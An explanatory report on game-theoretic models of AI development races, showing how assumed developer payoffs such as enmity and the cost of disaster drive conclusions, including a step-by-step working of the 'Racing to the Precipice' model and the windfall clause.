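# How assumed developer payoffs drive the conclusions of AI race models

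## Race models and the payoffs they assume

A race model is a game-theoretic model in which the developers of a technology trade safety against the chance of finishing first. Economists, philosophers and security researchers use such models to work out when competing AI developers, whether companies or states, will cut corners on safety and when they will hold back. The question became practical in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower capability growth so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount the episode in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* and identify the obstacle as each company's possible reasoning that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead.

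Whether that reasoning is sound depends on how much the company values winning, how much it minds a rival's success and how much it fears a disaster. A modeller must put numbers on all of these, called payoffs, before computing anything from a race model. In the simplest models, the assumed payoffs determine nearly all of the conclusion, because a single comparison between two of them determines whether restraint can last.

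### A race between two developers

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a very simple race between two countries, though the players could also be two companies. Both choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives up risk reduction for speed. Exactly one of them will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The first gets a payoff A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which covers misuse, loss of control and war. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. When only one accelerates, the slower player comes first with probability x, which is below one half.

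Each player here chooses between gambles, and game theorists assume that it picks the one with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's payoff times its probability. Suppose, for illustration, that A = 10, B = 2, x = 0.25 and c = 1. If both players keep to the baseline, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If only one accelerates, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7, and the other expects 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2 = 4. If both accelerate, each expects 5.

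If both players show restraint, each gets 6, but either could get 7 by speeding up alone. If both speed up, each gets 5, and a player that slowed down alone would get only 3. Mutual acceleration is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Both players would still prefer mutual restraint.

If c rises from 1 to 3 and the other values stay the same, accelerating alone brings 5, less than the 6 from mutual restraint, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium. Mutual acceleration also remains an equilibrium, because it brings each developer 3, while slowing down alone would bring only 1. In general, a developer gains by accelerating against a restrained rival when (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c. The left side is the extra chance of coming first times the advantage of first place over second, and the right side is the loss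 from the added danger.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Four expected payoffs define a symmetric race with two strategies. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is developer 1's expected payoff and the second is developer 2's.

Prisoner's dilemma:

| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Developer 1 races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

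Trust dilemma:

| | Developer 2 holds back | Developer 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Developer 1 races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two tables differ only in the payoff for racing alone, which is 4 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in the trust dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing whether its rival is restrained (4 against 3) or races (1 against 0), so racing is a dominant strategy and mutual racing is the only equilibrium. In the trust dilemma, sometimes called a stag hunt or a coordination game, a developer prefers restraint if its rival is restrained (3 against 2) and races only if it expects its rival to race (1 against 0), so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria.

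Much of the debate over AI races is about which payoff table applies, so choosing one at the start largely determines a model's conclusion. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium, although mutual cooperation would bring the most growth. This result follows from the choice of game, because the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma drive both sides to a bad outcome by definition. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, assume that states care most about survival, add the dangers of war, loss of control and a domestic seizure of power, and conclude that the states face a trust dilemma.

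In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) revise two of the payoffs in a race, and only the change to the payoff for racing alone stops racing from being strictly dominant. They start with the payoffs that advocates of racing assume: 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing, and 0 for holding back alone. They then argue at length that a race brings several independent risks of catastrophe, and lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1, but racing remains dominant. Next they question whether the first developer would gain a decisive lead, given that rivals can steal its models or sabotage its data centres, and lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Racing alone now ties with mutual restraint, so racing is no longer strictly dominant. However, it is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. Their argument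 about catastrophe would have weakened the case for racing more if they had also applied the risk to the payoff for racing alone, since a developer racing by itself can also cause a disaster.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to attend to little beyond the ordering of their payoffs. The ordering determines the equilibria, but how much a developer must trust its rival for restraint to be the better choice also depends on the sizes of the payoffs. Suppose a developer in the trust dilemma above thinks its rival will hold back with probability q. Restraint then has an expected payoff of 3q and racing has 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is better only if q exceeds one half. Katzke and Futerman's example has payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone (their table lists the column player first). The ordering is the same, but restraint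 is now better once q exceeds one ninth. Their conclusion that verification of a treaty could be far from perfect relies on the large gap between the payoffs for mutual restraint and racing alone.

### What a payoff of 10 means

A payoff number in a race model means nothing by itself. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Like the Celsius scale, that function has no natural zero or unit. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes no choices, so only ratios of differences between payoffs carry meaning.

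A developer that values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 0.5 and disaster at 0 has the same preferences as one that values them at 100, 0 and −100. Each is indifferent between a certain safe success for its rival and a coin toss between its own safe success and disaster. Setting disaster at 0 therefore doesn't mean that it is harmless, and even a value of minus a million is meaningful only relative to the values of the other outcomes.

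The condition that Abraham and colleagues derive depends on the ratio of the shared cost, c, to the gap between first and second place, A − B. When x is 0.25, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the cost exceeds a quarter of the gap. Because x cannot fall below zero, a cost above half the gap ends the dilemma however much speed helps.

### The choices every race model makes

Four choices recur: the value of winning, the value of a rival's safe success, the value of disaster, and who suffers the disaster.

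A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, compares the benefit of winning with the harm of disaster. If neither side builds superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), the payoff is 0. A side that builds alone gains W, unless it loses control of its system, which has probability p and a payoff of −D. Building alone is therefore worse than not building when pD exceeds (1 − p)W, or equivalently when p exceeds 1/(1 + D/W). If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The post responds to Hunter Ash’s claim that mutual restraint fails unless the probability of disaster is well above 50 percent. A threshold that high requires disaster to be no worse than winning is good. One commenter replied that some leaders may see the stakes roughly that way, if they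 expect superintelligence to save them from ageing and death. Katzke and Futerman hold that any non-negligible probability of catastrophe would make both states prefer not to build, but by the same formula a 5 percent chance is enough only if disaster is at least 19 times as bad as winning is good.

A rival's safe success drops out of that formula but enters the game of Abraham and colleagues through B, because the two models assume different outcomes when both sides hold back. In the forum post, nobody builds. Abraham and colleagues assume that somebody always does, so restraint only slows the race, and each side may still lose. The worse second place is, the stronger the incentive to speed up. Modellers seldom point out that the outcome of mutual restraint is also a choice about payoffs.

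Changing only the value assigned to disaster can reverse a model's result. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets the payoff of a safe win at 1, gives racing a fixed 15 percent risk of disaster, and lets the loss from disaster exceed 1. When that loss is large enough, two evenly matched states each find a moratorium in their own interest. Such a threshold is unsurprising if the loss can grow without limit, but the model also estimates where it lies and finds conditions under which the more capable of two unequal states pauses while the other races.

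Most of these models assume that a disaster harms every player, whoever caused it. Abraham and colleagues subtract the same loss, c, from payoffs whether one country accelerates or both do. Mutual racing is therefore always an equilibrium in their game, because accelerating adds no danger once a rival has done so. If a second racer added enough danger, restraint could be the best response even to a racing rival.

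Other models use a private disaster, which harms only the player who cut corners. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that finishes behind never faces the setback, however many corners it cut. In a single round, the related game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is neither of the two dilemmas, because each company gets 2 if both cut corners and only 1 if both are cautious. Over the whole race, each company gets 59 if both are always cautious. If both always cut corners, each can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of escaping the setback. Racing therefore leaves both worse off only when the risk of a setback is above about 13 percent.

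### From patent races to shared disaster

Economists had modelled races for decades before anyone applied such models to AI. Around 1980, Glenn Loury, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde, and Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz modelled firms competing to develop a new technology, and related the number of firms to the speed of research. Later models let firms watch each other's progress, so that a firm that was behind might overtake the leader or give up. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, research in those models creates no common danger. The game of Abraham and colleagues comes close to such a race if the shared cost, c, is 0. Each country still gains by accelerating alone, but when both accelerate, each expects 6, the same as when neither does. A shared cost makes mutual racing worse than mutual restraint, and a large enough one also lets restraint hold.

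Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effects of the prize and the shared hazard in a model of companies that all lose their stakes in a disaster. He computes how much a month's delay must lower the cumulative hazard, the accumulated risk of disaster, before a company will accept it. Under a rule binding all three companies in his example, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the hazard by 0.25 percentage points. A racing company requires about 8.3 points: the same 0.25 for impatience, another 0.5 because it counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates, and 7.5 for the better odds of winning the prize. The 7.5 depends on Gan's assumption that racing companies put half their computing power into research, because he fits the strength of the contest to produce that share.

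### Payoffs assumed, misjudged and changed

People arguing about races tend to confuse three kinds of payoff: those a modeller has fixed, those the players misjudge, and those the race itself changes. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15 percent risk in their model. They also observe that states act on the perceived cost of disaster, and they cite open letters and opinion polls to show that this perceived cost is rising. That evidence concerns people's beliefs about the cost, not the actual cost. A developer can also misjudge what its rival wants. And a race may change the payoffs while it runs, for instance by creating hostility that makes a rival's success harder to bear. Payoffs that change in this way are endogenous, meaning that the process under study produces them.

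The claim that racing provokes racing shows how easily the three are confused. In the trust dilemma above, a developer that learns its rival is racing will race too, because racing then yields 1 and holding back yields 0. Its behaviour changes even though its payoffs stay the same. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that a race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they are more confident that racing changes a rival's perceived incentives than that it changes the actual ones.

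Which remedies work also depends on the game assumed. Katzke and Futerman note that a binding commitment changes payoffs, whereas verification only reveals what the other side is doing, and they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's survival. Verification may be enough in a trust dilemma, because a developer that can see its rival holding back has no reason to race. It achieves nothing in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because racing against a rival that holds back yields a payoff of 4.

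## The racing-to-the-precipice model, step by step

In most of the games described so far, each developer can either race or hold back. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each developer choose how much safety to give up, so its model gives a probability of disaster as well as showing whether restraint can last. The paper first appeared as a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, and a journal version followed in *AI & Society* in 2016. Other researchers have since added luck, profit-sharing pledges and other features to the model, but the basic version is short enough to work through by hand.

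### The rules of the race

Armstrong and colleagues model n competing developers, which they call teams. Each team has a capability, c, drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk, because no other team's system ever runs.

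A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its system works, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's system works. Every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much worse a rival's safe success is for a team than its own. The values 1 and 0 only fix the scale, so enmity is the only payoff parameter the modeler has to choose.

Each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit, so μ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Dropping all precautions raises a team's score by ten times the largest possible capability gap if μ is 0.1, but by only a tenth of the largest possible gap if μ is 10. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, interpret μ as the average difficulty of building the technology relative to the difficulty of making it fully safe.

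If two teams have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and both choose total safety, the stronger team wins and there is no disaster. But the weaker team could win by lowering its safety level to just under 0.7, which would give it an expected payoff of almost 0.7. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − e, so it gains by cutting safety only if e is above 0.3. The stronger team can foresee this and may cut its own safety first.

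Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium of this process. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its safety slightly in response to the others. They solve the model for three cases, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

### No information

Armstrong and colleagues defend the assumption that a team doesn't know its own capability. They point out that AI researchers know what resources and knowledge they have, but not how hard AI is to build or which route will lead to it.

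Because nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its score rises by ε and its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. With μ = 1, for example, a cut of 0.01 adds about one percentage point. The number of teams doesn't affect this increase. With more teams, the top two scores are closer together, but any given team is less likely to be in second place, and the two effects cancel.

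Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally safe rival is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε × es/μ.

The cut also has a cost. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its system is now less safe by ε, so it loses ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses total safety. The gain from reducing safety grows with the safety level s, because a win is worth more when the winning system is likely to work. Teams therefore gain by reducing safety when it is above the equilibrium level and by increasing it when it is below.

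The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. With two teams and μ = 1, maximum enmity (e = 1) gives a safety level of 0.5 and a risk of 50 percent. At e = 0.5, the safety level reaches 1 and the risk falls to zero.

### Private information

A team that knows its own capability, x, can adjust its safety level to match, so the solution is now a rule, s(x), instead of a single number. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a more capable team always ends up with a higher score, since otherwise the team would do better to destroy some of its capability. The most capable team therefore wins. With two teams, a team of capability x wins with probability x/μ.

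If it lowers its safety by ε, it overtakes a rival whose score was up to ε higher. To find the chance of that, one has to know how tightly the scores are packed. More capable teams also choose more safety, so their scores differ by less than their capabilities do. If safety rises by s′ for each extra unit of capability, the score rises by only 1 − s′. A cut of ε therefore overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′) more capable, and the chance that the rival lies in that band is ε/((1 − s′)μ). Each such win is again worth es more than a loss. The cost is ε times the chance of having won anyway, x/μ. Setting the gain equal to the cost and cancelling ε and μ gives

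es/(1 − s′) = x.

A rule of the form s = ax solves this equation if ea = 1 − a, which makes a equal to 1/(1 + e). With two teams, then, s(x) = x/(1 + e). With n teams there are n − 1 rivals to overtake, the gain is correspondingly larger, and the rule becomes

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

again with a ceiling of 1.

At maximum enmity, the team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the team with a capability of 0.5 chooses 0.25. The stronger team wins, and the risk is 60 percent. At an enmity of e = 0.5, the stronger team chooses a safety level of about 0.53, and the risk falls to 47 percent.

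Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk before anyone's capability is known by averaging over the winner's possible capabilities. The most capable of n teams has an average capability of nμ/(n + 1), so the average risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1. When μ is larger, the most capable teams are completely safe, and the average risk is (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ).

Armstrong and colleagues don't point out that, with two teams and μ = 1, their formula gives a risk of at least one third for any e above zero, however small. A team with no capability almost never wins, so it loses nothing by dropping its precautions, and any enmity at all is enough to make it do so. Its score is then 0. A team of capability x that chose a safety level above x would have a negative score and lose even to this rival, so no team chooses a safety level above its capability. Since the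 better of two teams has an average capability of two thirds, the winner's average safety cannot exceed two thirds.

### Public information

When every team knows every capability, only the gap between the top two matters. Call it Δ, and suppose the leader chooses a safety level s. To overtake, the laggard must set its own level just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. It has no reason to overtake if

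s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can thus choose a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1, without tempting the second-place team to give up safety to win. Teams further back would have to give up even more safety, so they are less tempted.

The teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so the gap is 0.3. At maximum enmity the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the risk is 70 percent. At e = 0.5 the safety level is 0.6 and the risk is 40 percent. If the laggard's capability were 0.75, the gap would shrink to 0.05, and at e = 0.5 the risk would rise from 40 to 90 percent. With private information the same change would make no difference, because the leader wouldn't know that its rival was close.

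Averaging over all possible gaps gives a risk of 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ is below e. If μ is above e, some leaders are far enough ahead to be completely safe, and the risk becomes

1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

With two teams this simplifies to e/μ − e²/(3μ²).

### The numbers for two teams

With two teams and μ = 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | No information | Private information | Public information |
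|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |

The rows differ only in how much a team values a rival's safe success. The technology, the teams' capabilities and the harm from a disaster are the same in each. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 eliminates the risk when teams have no information, but lowers it by 25 percentage points when information is public and by only 11 points when information is private.

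Enmity has less effect with private information because of how e enters the formulas. With no information or public information, e and μ appear only as the ratio μ/e, so halving enmity has the same effect as doubling the range of capability. With private information and two teams, e appears only in the divisor 1 + e. Halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces that divisor from 2 to 1.5, and eliminating enmity reduces it only to 1.

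The change in enmity also affects whether private or public information is more dangerous. In the table, the two are equally dangerous at e = 1, but private information is clearly worse at e = 0.5. If μ is 1.5, public information is riskier at e = 1 (52 percent, against 50 percent for private), but private information is riskier at e = 0.5 (33 percent, against 30 percent for public).

In all three information cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had chosen total safety, so cutting corners adds danger without changing any team's place in the race. Bova and colleagues give a formula for each team's expected payoff before it knows its capability. Each of the n teams wins with probability 1/n, and win or lose, it gets something only if the winner's system works. With two teams, μ = 1, maximum enmity and public information, each team expects 1/6, compared with 1/2 if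 both could commit to total safety. As in the prisoner's dilemma, competition leaves both teams worse off, although the size of the loss varies smoothly with the level of enmity, e.

### Other equilibria with public information

Armstrong and colleagues give Δ/e as the leader's safety level when information is public. The game also has other equilibria, which they don't mention, where the leader's safety level is anywhere from Δ to the smaller of Δ/e and 1. The following check is not from their paper.

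For any s in that range, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the leader chooses safety level s and the laggard chooses s − Δ, assuming that ties go to the leader. These choices make the scores equal, so the leader wins and gets s. With more safety it would lose and get only (1 − e)(s − Δ), and with less it would still win but at greater risk. The laggard gets (1 − e)s. More safety would leave it behind with the same payoff. Less safety would let it win, but with a payoff below s − Δ, which is no improvement as long as s is at most Δ/e. The leader's safety level can't be below Δ in equilibrium, because the leader would then be ahead even of a laggard that took no precautions, and could add safety and still win.

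At e = 0.5, a leader with a capability of 0.8 and a rival at 0.5 could therefore settle on any safety level between 0.3 and 0.6. At 0.3, the laggard takes no precautions. That choice doesn't directly harm the laggard, which never runs its system, but it forces the leader to take fewer precautions.

The published solution is the safest equilibrium in this range, and choosing another can change the results. If the leader always settled at Δ, the risk with two teams and μ = 1 would be 67 percent at every level of enmity, so reducing enmity would not lower it. At e = 0.5, the risk with public information could be anywhere from 42 to 67 percent, a range that includes the 56 percent risk with private information. The claim that public information is safer at e = 0.5 therefore depends on which equilibrium the teams reach. At maximum enmity, Δ and Δ/e are equal, so there is only one equilibrium.

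There are still good reasons to prefer the published solution. In the riskier equilibria, the laggard chooses so little safety that if the leader mistakenly let it win, it would be worse off than if it had lost. Raising its safety level to (1 − e)Δ/e, as in the published solution, would never leave the laggard worse off and would sometimes leave it better off. Both teams also have higher expected payoffs in the published solution (0.6 and 0.3 in the example, against 0.3 and 0.15 at the lower end). Finally, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) prove in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that when luck partly determines who wins, there is only one equilibrium with public information, and it approaches the published solution as the luck vanishes.

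### Which conclusions hold at every level of enmity

Armstrong and colleagues draw four conclusions about what makes a race more dangerous. The table uses their published solutions to show how much each conclusion depends on e. It leaves out e = 0, where no team minds losing, and races where the risk is already zero.

| Conclusion | Does it hold at every level of enmity? |
|---|---|
| Risk falls as capability matters more (higher μ) | Yes |
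| Risk falls as enmity falls | Yes, but with private information some risk may remain however low enmity is |
| Risk rises with the number of teams | Yes with no information or public information; only at some levels with private information |
| Risk rises with information | Yes when teams that knew nothing learn their own capabilities; only at some levels when they also learn their rivals' |

The conclusion about capability is the most robust. If teams gain little speed by skimping on precautions, they skimp less, whatever their level of enmity. With two teams and maximum enmity, raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 50 percent to zero with no information, from 67 to 33 percent with private information, and from 67 to 42 percent with public information. As μ approaches 0, teams abandon all precautions at every positive level of enmity. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that anyone can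 do much about μ, since the technology largely determines it, but they suggest steering research towards approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

"Racing to the Precipice" treats enmity as easier to influence, and recommends building trust between groups and nations, sharing discoveries, and merging projects. It also suggests that better coordination might let teams agree to leave the Nash equilibrium altogether. The advice is sound within the model, but how much it improves safety depends heavily on what the teams know. For two teams that know nothing about their capabilities, with μ = 1, reducing enmity below 0.5 brings no further benefit. For teams that know only their own capabilities, even reducing enmity to 0.1 leaves a risk of 39 percent.

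At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from zero to 60 percent with no information, from 56 to 72 percent with private information, and from 42 to 67 percent with public information. But with private information, extra teams can also make a race safer. When teams don't know their rivals' capabilities, only low-capability teams take large risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely the best of them is to be weak. At e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

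Armstrong and colleagues recognise this reversal when μ is high, but write that extra teams "will certainly worsen the situation" when μ is low. But under their formula, when μ is 1 or below, a third team raises the risk only if e is above 1/7. At e = 0.1 and μ = 1, it lowers the risk slightly, from 39.4 to 37.5 percent. The exception is small, but it affects their recommendation to encourage mergers, because merging three teams into two would then slightly raise the risk unless it also reduced enmity.

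### Information as a hazard

The model's best-known result is that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term for a risk that arises from spreading true information. In their abstract, they write without qualification that the danger increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own.

The finding about a team's own capability holds at every positive level of enmity. Teams that know nothing about capabilities are always at least as safe as teams with private or public information, because each has an average chance of winning and therefore something to lose by cutting corners. Once teams learn their own capabilities, the weak ones know they have little to lose.

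Learning a rival's capability has a less predictable effect, because it makes a leader that is far ahead more cautious and a leader that is only just ahead more reckless. Which effect is larger depends on both e and μ. When μ is below e, public information is safer than private information at every level of enmity below 1, and equally dangerous at 1. In the main text of the 2013 report, Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge only that public information can be safer when μ and e are both low.

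When μ is high enough, the race is safer with private information than with public information. With private information, the race is dangerous only if the winner is weak. This requires all n teams to be weak, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. Public information makes the race dangerous whenever the top two teams are close in capability, which has a probability that shrinks only in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 percent with private information and 9.7 percent with public information.

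The value of μ above which public information is more dangerous than private information depends on enmity, e. For two teams and e up to about 0.6, the formulas put this threshold at ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e), which is about 1.7 at e = 0.5 and about 4.1 at e = 0.1. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a similar condition with (1 + e) cubed, which would raise the threshold at e = 0.5 to 2.4. The cube appears to be an error, because at e = 0.5 and μ = 2 the 2013 formulas already give a higher risk with public information (23 percent) than with private information (19 percent).

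Based on this result, Armstrong and colleagues would encourage teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to keep it secret when either is high, though they expect outsiders to have limited influence over what teams know. They also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that teams may need to reach an agreement. To follow the advice, a policymaker would need to estimate both enmity and how much capability matters. For example, with two teams and μ = 2, secrecy is safer at e = 0.5, but openness is safer at e = 0.1, with a risk of 5 percent compared with 10 percent for secrecy.

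## What the enmity parameter measures

The enmity parameter, e, compares two differences in value, only one of which involves the rival. It can therefore be high for a developer that likes its rival and low for one that detests its rival. This means e is not a measure of hostility, although its name suggests that it is, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing it by building trust.

### Three outcomes, one ratio

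Suppose a developer values its own safe success at 100, a rival's at 40 and disaster at −100. On the 0-to-1 scale of the racing-to-the-precipice model, the rival's success comes to 140/200, or 0.7. That equals 1 − e, so e is 0.3. In general,

e = (own win − rival's win) / (own win − disaster),

where both wins are safe ones.

If the developer then learns more about what a disaster would involve and lowers its value to −1,100, e falls to 60/1,200, or 0.05. The developer still loses 60 points if the rival wins, and its attitude toward the rival hasn't changed. For two such developers with μ = 1, the risk of disaster falls from 27 to 5 percent with public information and from 49 to 37 percent with private information.

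Enmity is also the highest risk of disaster that a developer would accept to win in place of a perfectly safe rival. A developer that wins with a probability p of disaster has an expected payoff of 1 − p, while a perfectly safe rival's win is worth 1 − e to it, so it prefers to win itself whenever p is below e. By this measure, some values in the literature are extreme. Emery-Xu and colleagues plot several of their main results at an enmity of 0.9, which describes a state that would accept almost a 90 percent chance of disaster to keep a perfectly safe rival from winning.

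Bova and colleagues say an enmity of 0.4 means that a firm regards a rival's win as 40 percent as bad as disaster. That is correct if the baseline for both is the firm's own success, not the world today. A firm with an enmity of 0.4 could still expect a rival's safe AI to leave it better off than it is today.

### Why enmity can be high

Emery-Xu and colleagues give two reasons why enmity may be high. The first is that states may already be rivals. The United States ignored some of Robert Oppenheimer's concerns about the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first, and the researchers presume that it would have taken less risk if the competitor had been Britain. The second is that losing the race may do a lot of harm. By contrast, a race to build the next fighter jet should involve little corner-cutting, even between bitter enemies, because coming second does little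 harm.

Both reasons affect enmity through the numerator of the ratio, and so does a bigger prize. If the developer in the example valued its own success at 1,000 instead of 100, its enmity would rise from 0.3 to 0.87.

A milder view of disaster raises the ratio by shrinking its denominator. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat views of disaster as a separate factor that depends on regime type. They suggest, in line with research on military casualties, that democracies mind disasters more than autocracies do, and they let the payoff from disaster vary between states. But if two similar states with enmity of 0.5 both value disaster at 0.2 instead of 0, the effect is the same as raising their enmity to 0.5/(1 − 0.2), or 0.625. For such states, the finding that milder views of disaster make races riskier is equivalent to the finding that greater enmity does. Their further claim, that a democracy cuts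 its own safety when it faces an autocracy, does require the two states to value disaster differently.

The table shows three ways for enmity to double from 0.3.

| Change | Own win | Rival's win | Disaster | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 40 | −100 | 0.3 |
| The developer comes to dislike its rival | 100 | −20 | −100 | 0.6 |
| Coming second would ruin the developer | 100 | −20 | −100 | 0.6 |
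| The developer takes a milder view of disaster | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0.6 |

The enmity parameter can take the same value whether a developer dislikes its rival or would suffer a material loss if the rival won, but the two cases call for different remedies. Building trust may help with dislike, but it does little for a company that has nothing against its rival and would go bankrupt if it lost.

For that company, a better remedy is to share the prize. Bova and colleagues analyse a windfall clause, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and others under which developers promise in advance to give a share of any enormous AI profits to good causes. Suppose that each developer has an enmity of 0.5, pledges half of the prize, and regards money going to those causes as 20 percent as bad as disaster, which Bova and colleagues call a donation enmity of 0.2. The winner now gets 0.5 from the profits it keeps and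 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from the donation, or 0.9 in total. The loser gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 from the winner's profits and the same 0.4 from the donation, or 0.65. The gap between winning and losing shrinks to 0.25, which divided by 0.9 gives an effective enmity of 0.28. With public information and μ = 1, the risk falls from 42 to 25 percent.

If the developers pledge the whole prize, each gets the same payoff whoever wins, so both choose total safety. Each developer's expected payoff is about 0.44 without the clause and 1 minus its donation enmity with it, so pledging everything is in its own interest as long as its donation enmity is below about 0.56. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs. They also concede that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and break its promise.

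The calculation treats the prize as divisible. If a state fears the power that AI would give its rival, and giving money away wouldn't reduce that power, the clause lowers enmity by less than the amount the formula gives.

If a developer thinks a disaster would be only mildly bad, neither trust nor shared profits will change that view. Evidence about the danger might, if the developer has underestimated it, but not if the developer understands the danger and minds it less than others do.

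### Believing one's own laboratory is safer

A developer with no enmity can also act as if it had high enmity. The following derivation is original to this report.

Consider a benevolent developer, which doesn't care who builds the first AI as long as it is safe. Its enmity is 0. But it thinks that its rival is less competent, so that a rival system built with safety level s has only a probability ks of working, where k is below 1. A win by the rival is then worth ks to this developer. In the original model a rival's win is worth (1 − e)s, so the developer acts exactly as if its enmity were

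e = 1 − k.

If two developers each think this of the other, with k = 0.6 and μ = 0.5, and neither knows anyone's capability, each acts as if e = 0.4 and chooses a safety level of μ/(2e), or 0.625. If both are wrong about the other, the risk is 37.5 percent. The risk would be zero if they trusted each other's competence, because both would then choose total safety.

Each laboratory thinks its own system would be the safer one if both took equal precautions, so they can't both be right. If one of them is right, its own system works with probability 0.625 and its rival's with probability 0.6 × 0.625, or 0.375. Each wins half the time, so the risk is 50 percent. If both had taken full precautions, the risk would have been 20 percent, because the weaker laboratory's system would still have failed in 40 percent of its wins.

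Most of the added risk comes from the distrust being mutual. If only one developer mistakenly distrusts its rival, it lowers its safety level to about 0.94 while the other stays at 1, and the risk is about 3.5 percent.

The remedies for the other sources of enmity don't help here. A benevolent developer already wishes its rival well and doesn't mind who gets the profits. Stronger evidence about how bad a disaster would be makes no difference, because the value of disaster isn't in the formula. Anything that raises k might help, such as sharing safety techniques or letting outside inspectors compare the two laboratories, although an inspection could backfire if it showed that one of them was right.

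When a developer has ordinary enmity as well, the two combine to give an effective enmity of 1 − k(1 − e). For the developer with values of 100, 40 and −100, e is 0.3, and a k of 0.6 raises the effective enmity to 0.58. Lowering the value of disaster to −1,100 reduces the effective enmity to 0.43, but it cannot fall below 0.4 however bad the disaster is.

### The saviour premium

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar motive from a different model and calls it the saviour premium. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and whoever deploys first bears a cost I. The system is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the first player wins a prize V and the other, in the simplest case, gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose D.

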